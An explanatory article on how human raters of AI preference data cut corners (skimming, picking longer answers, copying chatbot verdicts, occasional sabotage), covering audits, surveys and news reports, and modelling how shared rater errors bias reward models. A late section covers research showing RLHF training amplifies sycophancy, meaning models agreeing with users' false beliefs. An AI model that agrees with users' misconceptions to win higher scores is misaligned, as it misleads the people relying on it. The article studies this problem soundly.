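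The instructions told raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than 2 minutes 46 seconds on a pair. In that time, they had to read a prompt and two answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error and give each an overall score. Many raters can't have looked much up. Some may have skipped the search to earn more, which would be gaming, while others may have seen no need to check a confident answer. A record of their searches would help distinguish the two.

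Standard quality checks found nothing wrong. In an earlier round of the study, raters scored answers taken from a different prompt lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, but a rater can spot such a mismatch at a glance. Raters also marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence the separate scores. A supplier that collects several scores per response can check for this by seeing whether scores for unrelated qualities rise and fall together.

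Confident answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers couldn't tell whether confidence raised the scores or whether good answers came across as confident. Technical language had a correlation of 0.53 with quality ratings, and the raters may have been right to score these answers higher. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, though again the samples were small.

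A year later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described CriticGPT, language models trained to critique code. The researchers also ran these models on ChatGPT training data that OpenAI's own raters had marked "flawless" and confirmed hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks didn't involve code.

The count of "hundreds" doesn't give the share of flawless ratings that were wrong. A missed error also doesn't prove that the rater was careless. McAleese and colleagues found that the critics caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, so some errors probably escape people who are looking for them. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, so an auditor who uses one needs a person to confirm each error, and that person may be under the same time pressure as the original rater.

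### Differences between raters

If one rater in 20 takes shortcuts, an average over the whole dataset will barely show it, so an auditor needs to know who supplied each label. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed how much a dataset can depend on a few people. It examined three collections of questions and sentences that crowdworkers had written to train and test language models. In one, OpenBookQA, a single worker had written 24% of the examples.

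Telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger dataset. On a third dataset, CommonsenseQA, the rise was under two points and not statistically significant. When trained to identify the writer from the text alone, the model recognised the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it did poorly on MNLI, which had 380 writers.

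In the last test, the model had to answer questions by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was as much as 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions, though that figure is based on only about 44 questions. Some writers' questions might have been harder, so Geva and colleagues tested this by moving between 10% and 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had done worse because it had not learned the writer's habits. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

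A writer may have recognisable habits because she is filling in a template as fast as she can, or because everyone has a style. The method could still help suppliers find formulaic rubrics and demonstrations. It is less useful for preference labels, because a click has no style, but an auditor who knows the raters' identities can compare their choices. In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues add an attention setting $\theta$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

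$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When A leads by 2 points, a fully attentive rater ($\theta = 1$) chooses it 88% of the time, a half-attentive one ($\theta = 0.5$) chooses it 73% of the time, and someone guessing ($\theta = 0$) chooses it half the time. An auditor can estimate $\theta$ for each rater, but someone with unusual tastes will also get a low estimate, because the scores reflect what most people like. If most of the team chooses by length, the scores will reflect length, and careful raters will look inattentive.

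Completion times, usually measured as the gap between one submission and the next, can help reveal shortcuts. An ordinary reader needs about four minutes to read two responses totaling 1,000 words, so a label submitted after 40 seconds is worth checking. But the rater may have seen at once that one response was a refusal, or may have had several tasks open in different tabs.

A better test is to compare each rater's fast labels with her own slow ones. If she picks the longer response much more often when she labels quickly, she may be skimming. But she may also finish some pairs quickly because the longer response is obviously better, so the auditor should compare pairs of similar difficulty.

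Raters' habits can also change over months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends regular audits and calibration tasks, which let the supplier compare raters' standards over time. A rater who changes alone may be tired or cutting corners, but a whole team that changes in the same week has probably received new instructions.

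### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions avoid the problem of taste, because they compare a rater only with herself. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of self-consistency check in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They assume that a rater reads a pair carefully with some probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful reader would choose A with probability $p$, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is:

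$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta^2(2p-1)^2}{2}$$

For a pair where $p$ is 95%, a rater who always reads carefully will repeat her answer about 90% of the time, and one who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest will repeat hers about 60% of the time. But a rater who always picks the longer response will repeat her answer every time. Self-consistency checks therefore detect guessing but give high scores to raters who use shortcut rules, much as agreement scores do.

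*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent audit of this kind. It examined two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. They scored model responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The audit counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 were.

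The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of her own pairs, while the overall rate was 19.9%. If both figures are right, either raters with many similar pairs were much more consistent than raters with few, or the typical figure leaves out raters who were never inconsistent. In both cases, the overall rate is a poor estimate of how inconsistent any one rater was.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the rater gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of these cases the rater had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54. They attributed four to problems with the task. In one of these, a model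 had only repeated the prompt, and the rater gave it 47 and then 1, which suggests that she hadn't read it properly the first time.

The researchers based these categories partly on their own view of the content, since they assumed that nobody has a stable opinion about a greeting. The 44 cases come only from ratings that had changed, so they don't show how often raters lack a preference overall. PRISM's participants rated several models' replies side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve a lower score beside a better one.

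Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. Those criteria exclude people who paid no attention, but not people who read only as closely as the checks required, as many raters in Hosking and colleagues' study may have done. The inconsistency also varied with wording. When two PluriHarms prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

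In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that inconsistency makes the data too permissive. But someone who enters 100 for everything is perfectly consistent and very severe, so the difference may partly come from people who gave extreme scores without much thought.

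### Agreement rates and the claim that a fifth of labels are noise

Developers have published a few agreement rates for their own raters. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that the raters who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that raters in a separate group did so about 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers reported that year that they agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 76% for the raters OpenAI selected.

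An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate. At least three very different teams could agree 73% of the time:

- Everyone reads carefully, and opinion on each pair splits about 84/16.
- Everyone has the same taste but makes a mistake on 16% of pairs.
- Everyone has the same taste, but about a third of the labels are coin flips.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, because people who don't check facts will usually agree that there are no errors. Hosking and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, found reasonable agreement about factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But raters in the second part of their study missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

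Recent papers often report high noise rates in preference datasets, which may reflect confusion between disagreement and error. Liu and colleagues write in *How Humans Help LLMs* that researchers have observed noise rates above 20% in many of these datasets. They cite four papers from 2023 but don't define noise or name the datasets. One of the four, by Cui and colleagues, introduced UltraFeedback, which a language model labeled, so it isn't evidence of how often human raters are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise between 5% and 20%.

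Other papers count disagreement itself as error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists subjective judgement and disagreement between raters among the causes of "annotation errors". By that definition the claim is easily true, since 23% to 37% of paired judgements disagree in the published figures. But if two raters agree 73% of the time and every disagreement is a mistake, only 16% of labels are wrong, because one wrong label is enough to make a pair disagree.

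Attempts to measure noise directly have produced very different results. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
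| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags a label when a model trained on the data confidently predicts a different one. This happens without anyone rereading the responses, so a flag means only that the label was hard to predict. Cleanlab will flag unusual but sincere preferences and miss mistakes that most raters share. If most raters choose by length, the model will learn to predict those choices, and Cleanlab will flag the labels of careful raters who chose differently.

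The two highest rates may also have a technical cause. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 160,800 training pairs, and Pan and colleagues counted exactly twice as many samples, so they seem to have split each pair and judged the responses separately. The program would then have had to predict whether a response had won without the other response for comparison, and a mediocre response can easily beat a bad one.

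Researchers can measure error more directly when a task has a known goal. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's choices between recordings of simulated robot movements with the score the simulator gave each one. The choices contradicted the score in 60% of comparisons on one dataset and 55% on another, a mismatch the paper calls noise. Random guessing would contradict the score only about half the time, so carelessness can't easily explain the 60% figure. People were probably judging something the score didn't measure, such as how smooth the movement looked.

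This evidence supports the claim that two people who compare the same responses often choose differently, but it does not establish that a fifth of preference labels are mistakes.

### Telling laziness from taste

An auditor who can send new tasks to the same raters can learn much more than one who only has old labels. Showing a pair again in the reverse order would reveal a position habit. To reveal a length habit, the auditor can take a pair in which the longer response won and pad the other one with empty sentences until it is the longer of the two. Raters who use different methods should then behave differently:

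| How the rater chooses | Same pair again | Order reversed | Losing response padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both responses | Usually keeps her choice | Usually keeps it | Usually keeps it |
| Guesses | Keeps it half the time | Keeps it half the time | Keeps it half the time |
| Picks the first response | Always keeps it | Always switches | Always keeps it |
| Picks the longer response | Always keeps it | Always keeps it | Always switches |
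| Copies a chatbot | Usually keeps it | Depends on the chatbot | Depends on the chatbot |

If the chatbot is good enough, a rater who copies its answers is the only one likely to look like a careful reader in every column. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that preference datasets in general include repeated, reworded and reordered questions, and suggest that even a small set of repeats would help.

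An auditor who finds a preference for longer responses in old labels has to infer the cause from the pattern. Laziness should produce a strong preference in some raters, especially in their fastest labels. A real taste for detail should remain when raters take their time and weaken when the extra words add nothing. An instruction to reward thorough answers should affect the whole team from the day it arrived. These causes can overlap, since a rater who knows the guidelines favour detail has a good reason to start picking the longer response without reading.

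Public datasets rarely allow such comparisons. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label. They often include timestamps, include rater identities less consistently, and usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate anything twice. An outsider can use the more widely used datasets to measure how strongly the labels favour length, but not to determine whether the raters were lazy, liked detail or followed instructions.

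## What raters, researchers and leaked documents report

Raters can explain why they took a shortcut, which their labels alone can't reveal. Reviewers and the researchers who hire crowdworkers can describe the bad work they found and how they responded. These accounts are useful evidence about motives and working conditions, but they rarely show how common gaming is.

### Researchers who found model-written answers

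*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Most worked on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train machine learning models, so some of the work resembled what raters do for data suppliers. Forty-four of the 100 said they had seen model-written answers.

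The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed at least one case, not the share of answers that came from models. If a chatbot helped with one answer in 100, a researcher who collected 200 answers would have about an 87% chance of receiving at least one such answer. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen model use. The survey team takes this as a sign that less experienced colleagues were missing it, but experienced researchers have also run more studies and so had more chances to see it.

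The researchers relied mostly on impressions to judge whether workers had used AI. Twenty-eight of the 44 mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned workers who finished unusually fast. Fourteen noticed that different workers gave very similar answers. Only five used detection software, and nine had workers volunteer that they had used an AI tool.

Almost all of the 44 researchers who saw workers use language models had expected it, and 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one of them warned workers about using the models and 19 included attention checks, while fewer disabled copying and pasting or added a CAPTCHA. Five of the ten who expected the problem but took no precautions said they weren't sure what to do. These figures can't show whether precautions work, because they leave out any researchers whose precautions worked perfectly.

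The researchers also disagreed about what to do with the answers and the workers. They could choose more than one response:

| Response | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the answers | 25 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 |
| Kept them like any other answer | 6 |
| Rejected the submission | 17 |
| Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Withheld payment | 7 |
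| Took no action against the worker | 13 |

Taking no action against a worker is easy to defend when the only evidence is that they wrote fluently and finished quickly. A researcher can also discard a doubtful answer but still pay for it, which protects the data without punishing someone who may be innocent. A supplier could do the same, but one with plenty of applicants loses little by also removing the rater.

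The researchers also disagreed about when workers may use a model. Of the 120 who answered that question, 14 said never, while 61 described situations where some help was acceptable, such as correcting grammar. A supplier that forbids AI is therefore stricter than many of these researchers would be. Participation was voluntary, so people already worried about model use were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

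### Unpaid hours and uncertain work

Raters' accounts are mostly about money and time. The 160 Americans surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity worked for 28 suppliers and had been in the job for a median of one year. Their median wage was $15 an hour and their median paid week was 29 hours, which together come to $435 a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who worked 29 hours at the median wage and waited another eight unpaid would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

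Few respondents thought the metrics for staying in good standing were clear, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. A rater may read both responses carefully and still not know which one the supplier wants her to choose. She has to learn the standard from her mistakes, each of which may lower her score.

Some raters also lose money by taking time to learn the guidelines. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that British job advertisements for Outlier warned that lower rates might apply while people were being introduced to a project, and that the lower rate can be zero. Raters who are paid nothing for reading the guidelines have a financial reason to skim them, and people who barely know the rules then do the first paid tasks.

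Unpaid time was a problem before the recent growth in expert work. TIME reported on a survey of 250 people who worked on the five platforms that AI companies used most to find gig workers. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities, such as looking for work and taking tests. They earned an average of $2.15 an hour when that time is included, which implies about $2.94 per paid hour. The respondents came from many countries, so these amounts are a poor guide to American pay.

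Academic interviews about Outlier in Europe produced similar findings. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* ("What it is like to work training and evaluating an AI") describes an October 2026 study of 35 of the platform's contributors in 12 countries. The sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec interviewed them, and they shared their computers' network traffic so the researchers could see what data the platform collected about them. Almost all had a degree. Their income from Outlier averaged €1,214 a month, but some made more than €4,000 and others barely €100. Many depended on the platform for 70% to 100% of their income.

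A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier described one of his tasks to La Nación. He writes a prompt, a model gives two responses, and at least one of them must contain an error. He then grades both and picks the better one. If both are correct, he has to write a harder prompt, which gives a rater in a hurry a reason to count a debatable point as a mistake. A supplier that requires errors should therefore expect some of the reported errors to be false, though nothing in his account suggests that he reports false ones himself.

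The supply of work can also change without warning. In an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, contractors who trained AI for Uber said the company had told them to expect 20 to 40 hours a week. Some got close to full-time work, while others got no hours and were told to check again the following week. Uber did not respond to requests for comment. Arends and Cleary reported that another platform, Mindrift, celebrated its 10,000th member in an online chat group. A worker named Tasneem told them there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people". Mindrift replied that the number of tasks can fluctuate and that some contributors start only when new projects need them.

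Having too many raters makes speed more valuable, even for people paid by the hour. If tasks are scarce and go to whoever is free, a rater who finishes quickly can claim the next one before someone else does. Victoria, a communications expert using a pseudonym, described something similar to Bianet. She said the number of people on her project tripled at about the time the client cut the time limit for each task. She thought the aim was to keep tasks from sitting idle, but she saw only her own side of the project, and the client may have had another reason, such as a deadline.

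Smaller interview projects suggest that conditions vary greatly with qualifications. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. People with doctorates or equivalent qualifications could usually get more specialised tasks, and those in richer countries tended to earn more. Conclusions about poorly paid labellers may therefore not apply to a physicist who writes test questions.

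### Guessing the reviewer's answer

There is much less testimony about raters changing an answer to please a reviewer than about pay. The GlobalLogic worker with a 97% accuracy target and the former Outlier worker whose reviewer lacked business expertise both described pressure to match someone else's standard. Neither account shows that the worker answered dishonestly.

HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence") recounts a 2026 New Scientist interview with an AI trainer under the pseudonym Carol. She said she was terrified of losing her income, so she began using a language model to check her work for breaches of the guidelines. After that, it became easier to put everything through a model. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help write the scenario and another to help create the accompanying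 files. She feels somewhat guilty about this.

At first, Carol may have been supplying her own judgement and using the model to predict what a reviewer would object to. By the end, models were helping to produce the work. A detector or a contract might treat both uses as the same offence, but only the second clearly replaces the human contribution that the supplier wanted. Her account also suggests that strict scoring can push raters towards chatbots when a chatbot is the quickest way to find out what the rules require. A supplier could reduce that temptation by letting raters ask a person about unclear cases and paying them for the time.

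### Two kinds of trouble on work for Google

The clearest complaints about time come from people rating Google's AI, and they predate the Guardian's 2025 report of a halved timer. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarises Bloomberg's reporting from when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Workers said they sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge a response. They spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, but supplied internal training documents.

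Those documents show why three minutes could be too short. One task gave the rater a user's question, the chatbot's response, and a few machine-written sentences with their sources. Google warned raters that such answers might often misrepresent the source or add information that wasn't in it. To find those errors, a rater has to read the sources as well as the response. An ordinary reader can read about 750 words in three minutes, which leaves no time to compare anything. A rater who decides from the response alone may be gaming the timer, or may not have time to do more.

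The number of people who work under such limits is uncertain. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. The estimate comes from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters, not from Google, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. The three-minute limit applied only sometimes, so it would be misleading to assume that all 12,000 worked under it.

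In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that supplied training data to Google. According to Futurism's summary of Inc.'s findings, the program was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, it instead received large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and explanations of reasoning written by GPT. In many cases, the contractors who submitted it still got paid.

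Scale disputed Inc.'s account and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the work. Both sides could be largely right, because the documents describe what contractors submitted, while Scale's defence concerns what it delivered. A supplier might pay for work and later discard it, so payment shows that a contractor passed whatever check decided her pay, but not that Google trained a model on what she wrote.

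The word "spam" also covers very different kinds of work. Someone who types gibberish does not score well on any measure of quality and gets paid only if nobody checks. Incorrect information may come from a spammer or from someone who made an honest mistake. A fluent explanation written by GPT is closest to gaming in the strict sense, since it can satisfy a reviewer who wants to see careful reasoning. Google could not tell from a combined count of all three how much of the data contained convincing work that no expert had done.

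### Trainers who used chatbots

One of the workers New Scientist interviewed used AI for training tasks despite the rules, then was promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. HuffPost Greece gives his pseudonym as Bob. The platform was Outlier, according to extracts in a forum discussion started by Infrapink. A program there took screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and Bob checked them for signs of a chatbot.

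He said management's attitude varied from mild tolerance to an outright ban. If supervisors enforce the same rule differently, two raters who work the same way can face very different risks of removal. An honest rater may notice that colleagues who use chatbots are keeping their jobs. Bob's promotion shows that at least one person who used AI still gained authority over other people's work, though he may have been a good rater in other ways.

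Another trainer, identified by the pseudonym Alice, said AI use was widespread, although every company she had worked for had clear instructions against it and the companies were obviously trying to catch people. She didn't think they could stop it, believed only careless users got caught, and felt no guilt. She argued that suppliers who wanted good data should offer good contracts instead of poor pay and projects that ended without notice.

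Alice is well placed to report that she avoided detection, but not how many others did. Her estimate of how common the practice is probably comes from colleagues she talks to, and people who break a rule may be more open with each other than with those who follow it. If use is as concentrated among raters as it is among crowdworkers, it could seem normal in one group and be rare in another.

### Removals and sabotage on OpenAI projects

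The most recent case has evidence from both workers and managers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that suppliers had removed multiple contractors for using AI. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects could include more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". In a group of 5,000, "tons" could mean 50 people (1%) or 500 (10%).

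One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Low pay may not fully explain such cases, since a well-paid rater can still be bored or unsure of her answers. IBTimes Australia says some assignments in this area have reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, though it doesn't connect that rate to anyone who lost their job.

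The instructions for reviewers show how hard it is to enforce the ban. According to Cox, one document forbids reviewers to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern of a person's work. Reviewers look for signs similar to those researchers mentioned in their survey, such as stock phrases and very fast completion. Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask each other whether they look AI-generated. One person said the answer was usually yes. Without an independent check on who wrote each example, agreement in the channel could just mean that the reviewers share suspicions.

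Reviewers must not use AI either, even for grammar or translation. This makes sense if the client is paying for a second human opinion, but somebody may then have to check the reviewers. If reviewers have their own targets, they face the same temptation as raters to approve work that looks right or to let a chatbot write their comments. Bob's history at Outlier shows that raters and reviewers can overlap.

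The document also tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, since an explanation would help people hide their AI use in future. This secrecy hurts raters who are wrongly accused. For example, someone who writes formulaic English because she learned it from textbooks can't easily defend herself if she doesn't know why the reviewer suspects her. A supplier could keep its general methods secret and still have a second reviewer check the disputed work without knowing the first decision.

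Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it enforces the ban in its contracts, invests heavily in detecting misuse, and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The statement does not address work a rater submitted before Mercor caught her. Removing her after three months on a project would not correct any problems in the work she had already submitted.

A fourth person who spoke to Cox was the contractor who sometimes sabotaged the training by choosing the worst response. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

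Deliberately choosing the worst response takes more work than most gaming, because the rater first has to identify it. It is also risky, because a rater who did it every time would fail nearly all her gold questions. Gold questions therefore put some limit on sabotage, but they are less useful against someone who does it only occasionally, since a supplier has to allow for honest mistakes.

Some raters have reason to resent the work. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own. But resentment is a poor predictor of sabotage in people who need the income. One anonymous contractor's account shows that sabotage happens, but not how common it is among raters who share those fears.

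### Do raters have good reason to cut corners?

Alice's argument about contracts makes some economic sense. The threat of removal deters a rater only if she expects the job to last, so a supplier that ends projects without warning weakens that threat. Suppose she earns $435 a week, could earn another $100 by cutting corners, and has a 5% chance each week of losing the job if she does. If she expects ten more weeks of work, her expected loss is about $218, so she earns more by working honestly. If she expects the project to end in three weeks, the expected loss is only about $65, which is less than the extra $100.

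If honest work takes 30 minutes and the supplier pays for 15, a rater has to accept half her advertised hourly wage, break the rules or leave. Leaving may be hard if she gets nearly all her income from one platform. It is reasonable to blame the supplier for at least part of the result, especially if it knows that 15 minutes is too short.

Gaming can still harm other raters. If a supplier bases its time estimates on past work, raters who use chatbots can make the targets harder for everyone else to meet. Suppose eight raters take 20 minutes over a task and two take 5 minutes with a chatbot. The average is 17 minutes, so a careful rater who needs 20 looks slow. She may also lose tasks to faster colleagues when work is scarce. Carol's account complicates the argument further, because her insecurity made her anxious to follow the rules, and that anxiety first led her to use a chatbot.

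The accounts of insecure work, tight limits and unclear scores come from several suppliers and countries, so one badly managed project is unlikely to explain them all. But they are less independent than the number of articles suggests. Futurism and Popular Science both summarise other outlets' investigations, and HuffPost Greece and the forum extracts draw on the same New Scientist interviews. Reporters also look for people with something to reveal, so a rater who reads every response and gets paid on time is unlikely to appear in an exposé. Many sources are anonymous because their contracts forbid them to talk, which makes their claims hard to check.

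Suppliers can reasonably reply that clients receive only the work that passes review. They also have a commercial reason to remove bad work, since a client who finds it can go elsewhere. Whether the reply is convincing depends on what kind of bad work their checks can find.

Suppose, with invented figures, that contractors submit 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are gibberish and 50 are plausible answers copied from a chatbot. If the checks remove 95% of the gibberish and 30% of the copied answers, the supplier can truthfully say that it removed most of the bad work. About 4% of what it delivers is still bad, and more than 90% of that is copied from a chatbot. A filter that catches crude spam more easily than fluent writing will always increase the share of the remaining bad work that looks good.

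A client could measure this by having trusted staff redo a random sample of delivered work without seeing the original labels. OpenAI's critic models found errors in work rated "flawless", which shows that some bad ratings reach the training data, though not that the raters were gaming the system.

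## What gamed labels do to reward models

A reward model can tolerate many bad labels if the mistakes are unrelated. Mistakes that many raters share do more harm, and raters who evade quality checks tend to make the same mistakes because they rely on the same signals that take little effort to check. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the size of the difference in harm.

### Random errors and shared errors

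Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two responses 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels will score the two responses about 1.39 apart, which is ln(0.80/0.20). If 30% of the labels are coin flips, the better response wins 71% of the time (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50) and the gap falls to about 0.90. The reward model then underestimates the difference but still ranks the better response first.

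Now suppose the 30% come from raters who always pick the longer response. The better response wins 86% of the time when it is longer (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3) and 56% when it is shorter (0.7 × 0.80). The table adds a closer pair, in which careful raters prefer the better response only 60% of the time. Score gaps are in brackets.

| How often the better response wins | Clear pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
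| All raters careful | 80% (1.39) | 60% (0.41) |
| 30% coin flips | 71% (0.90) | 57% (0.28) |
| 30% pick the longer; better response is longer | 86% (1.82) | 72% (0.94) |
| 30% pick the longer; better response is shorter | 56% (0.24) | 42% (−0.32) |

A reward model that scores only quality can't produce both 86% and 56%. It can fit both figures exactly by giving a response 1.03 points for being better and 0.79 for being longer, so length counts about three-quarters as much as quality. The basic training procedure doesn't discourage this, because length helps predict the labels.

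In the close pair, the better response loses if it is shorter, so the reward model ranks the two in the wrong order. If raters choose the longer response for 30% of labels regardless of quality, this happens whenever fewer than 71% of careful raters prefer the shorter one. Random labels can't reverse the order, because they move every win rate towards 50% but never past it.

If the better response is longer half the time, it wins 71% of clear pairs overall whether the careless raters flip coins or pick the longer response. An auditor who compared the labels with an expert's would therefore find the same error rate in both datasets, although only the second trains the reward model to score longer responses higher.

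### How training exploits the mistake

The next stage of training makes high-scoring responses more common. In the idealised case, the policy's probability of writing a response $y$ becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability, $r(y)$ is the score, and $\beta$ is larger when the developer lets the policy move further from its starting point.

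Suppose the starting model gives long answers to a prompt half the time, and its long and short answers are equally good. If the reward model scores them equally, the policy keeps writing long answers half the time. The bonus of 0.79 for length raises that share to 69% when $\beta$ is 1, 91% when it is 3 and 98% when it is 5, even though fewer than a third of the raters had the habit that produced the bonus.

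Random labels would shrink the gap in score between good and bad answers without adding a bonus for length, and the developer could make up for much of the smaller gap by training harder. When scores favour length, training harder makes the answers longer still. Length is also easier to change than accuracy, so the policy can raise its score with a longer answer even on prompts where it can't produce a better one.

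Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when responses that show it tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting model. They apply this result to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They also show that unlimited data doesn't remove the problem, because a reward model that fits biased preferences perfectly has the bias too.

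To see how often real reward models have this bias, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, sycophancy rose as they increased the number of answers. On the other prompts sycophancy fell, so choosing from more answers helped wherever the scores were right.

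The test doesn't show where the bias came from. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may sincerely find agreement supportive, or may share the user's misconception. A rater who picks the friendlier answer without checking the facts would produce the same labels.

### Copied verdicts and guessed majorities

Copying a chatbot's verdict is a shortcut, like choosing the longer response, but it is usually more accurate. Suppose 30% of the labels on pairs with a clearly better response are copied from a chatbot that picks the better response in 80% of those pairs and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If the other labels are also 80% accurate, overall accuracy stays at 80%, so checking it would not reveal the copying. But the better response gets 86% of the labels on pairs the chatbot judges correctly and only 56% on pairs it gets wrong. If the chatbot's mistakes follow a pattern,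 such as favoring responses with tidy headings, the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

Copying also makes the raters look more reliable. Two careful raters agree on a clear pair 68% of the time. If 30% of the labels are copies, two randomly chosen labels agree 71% of the time. If that 30% are coin flips instead, agreement falls to 59%. A supplier that tracked agreement would therefore notice the coin flips but take the copying as a sign of good work.

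*ABC-Align* (2026) builds this kind of error into a simulation. A "teacher" model labels pairs using the true scores plus a fixed tilt in one direction. With a larger tilt, more of its labels contradict the true scores, even though the simulation adds no random noise. This is a reasonable model of many raters copying a chatbot's verdicts, because they all repeat its consistent mistakes.

Raters who try to agree with each other exaggerate preferences, as when a 70/30 split becomes unanimous, and they can distort the scores even if only some of them do it. For example, careful raters might split 60/40 between a brisk response and a friendly one. If half the raters instead report what they expect the majority to choose, and guess correctly, the brisk response wins 80% of the time and the score gap grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The reward model then gives a mild difference in tone the same weight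 as a mistake that 80% of careful raters would object to.

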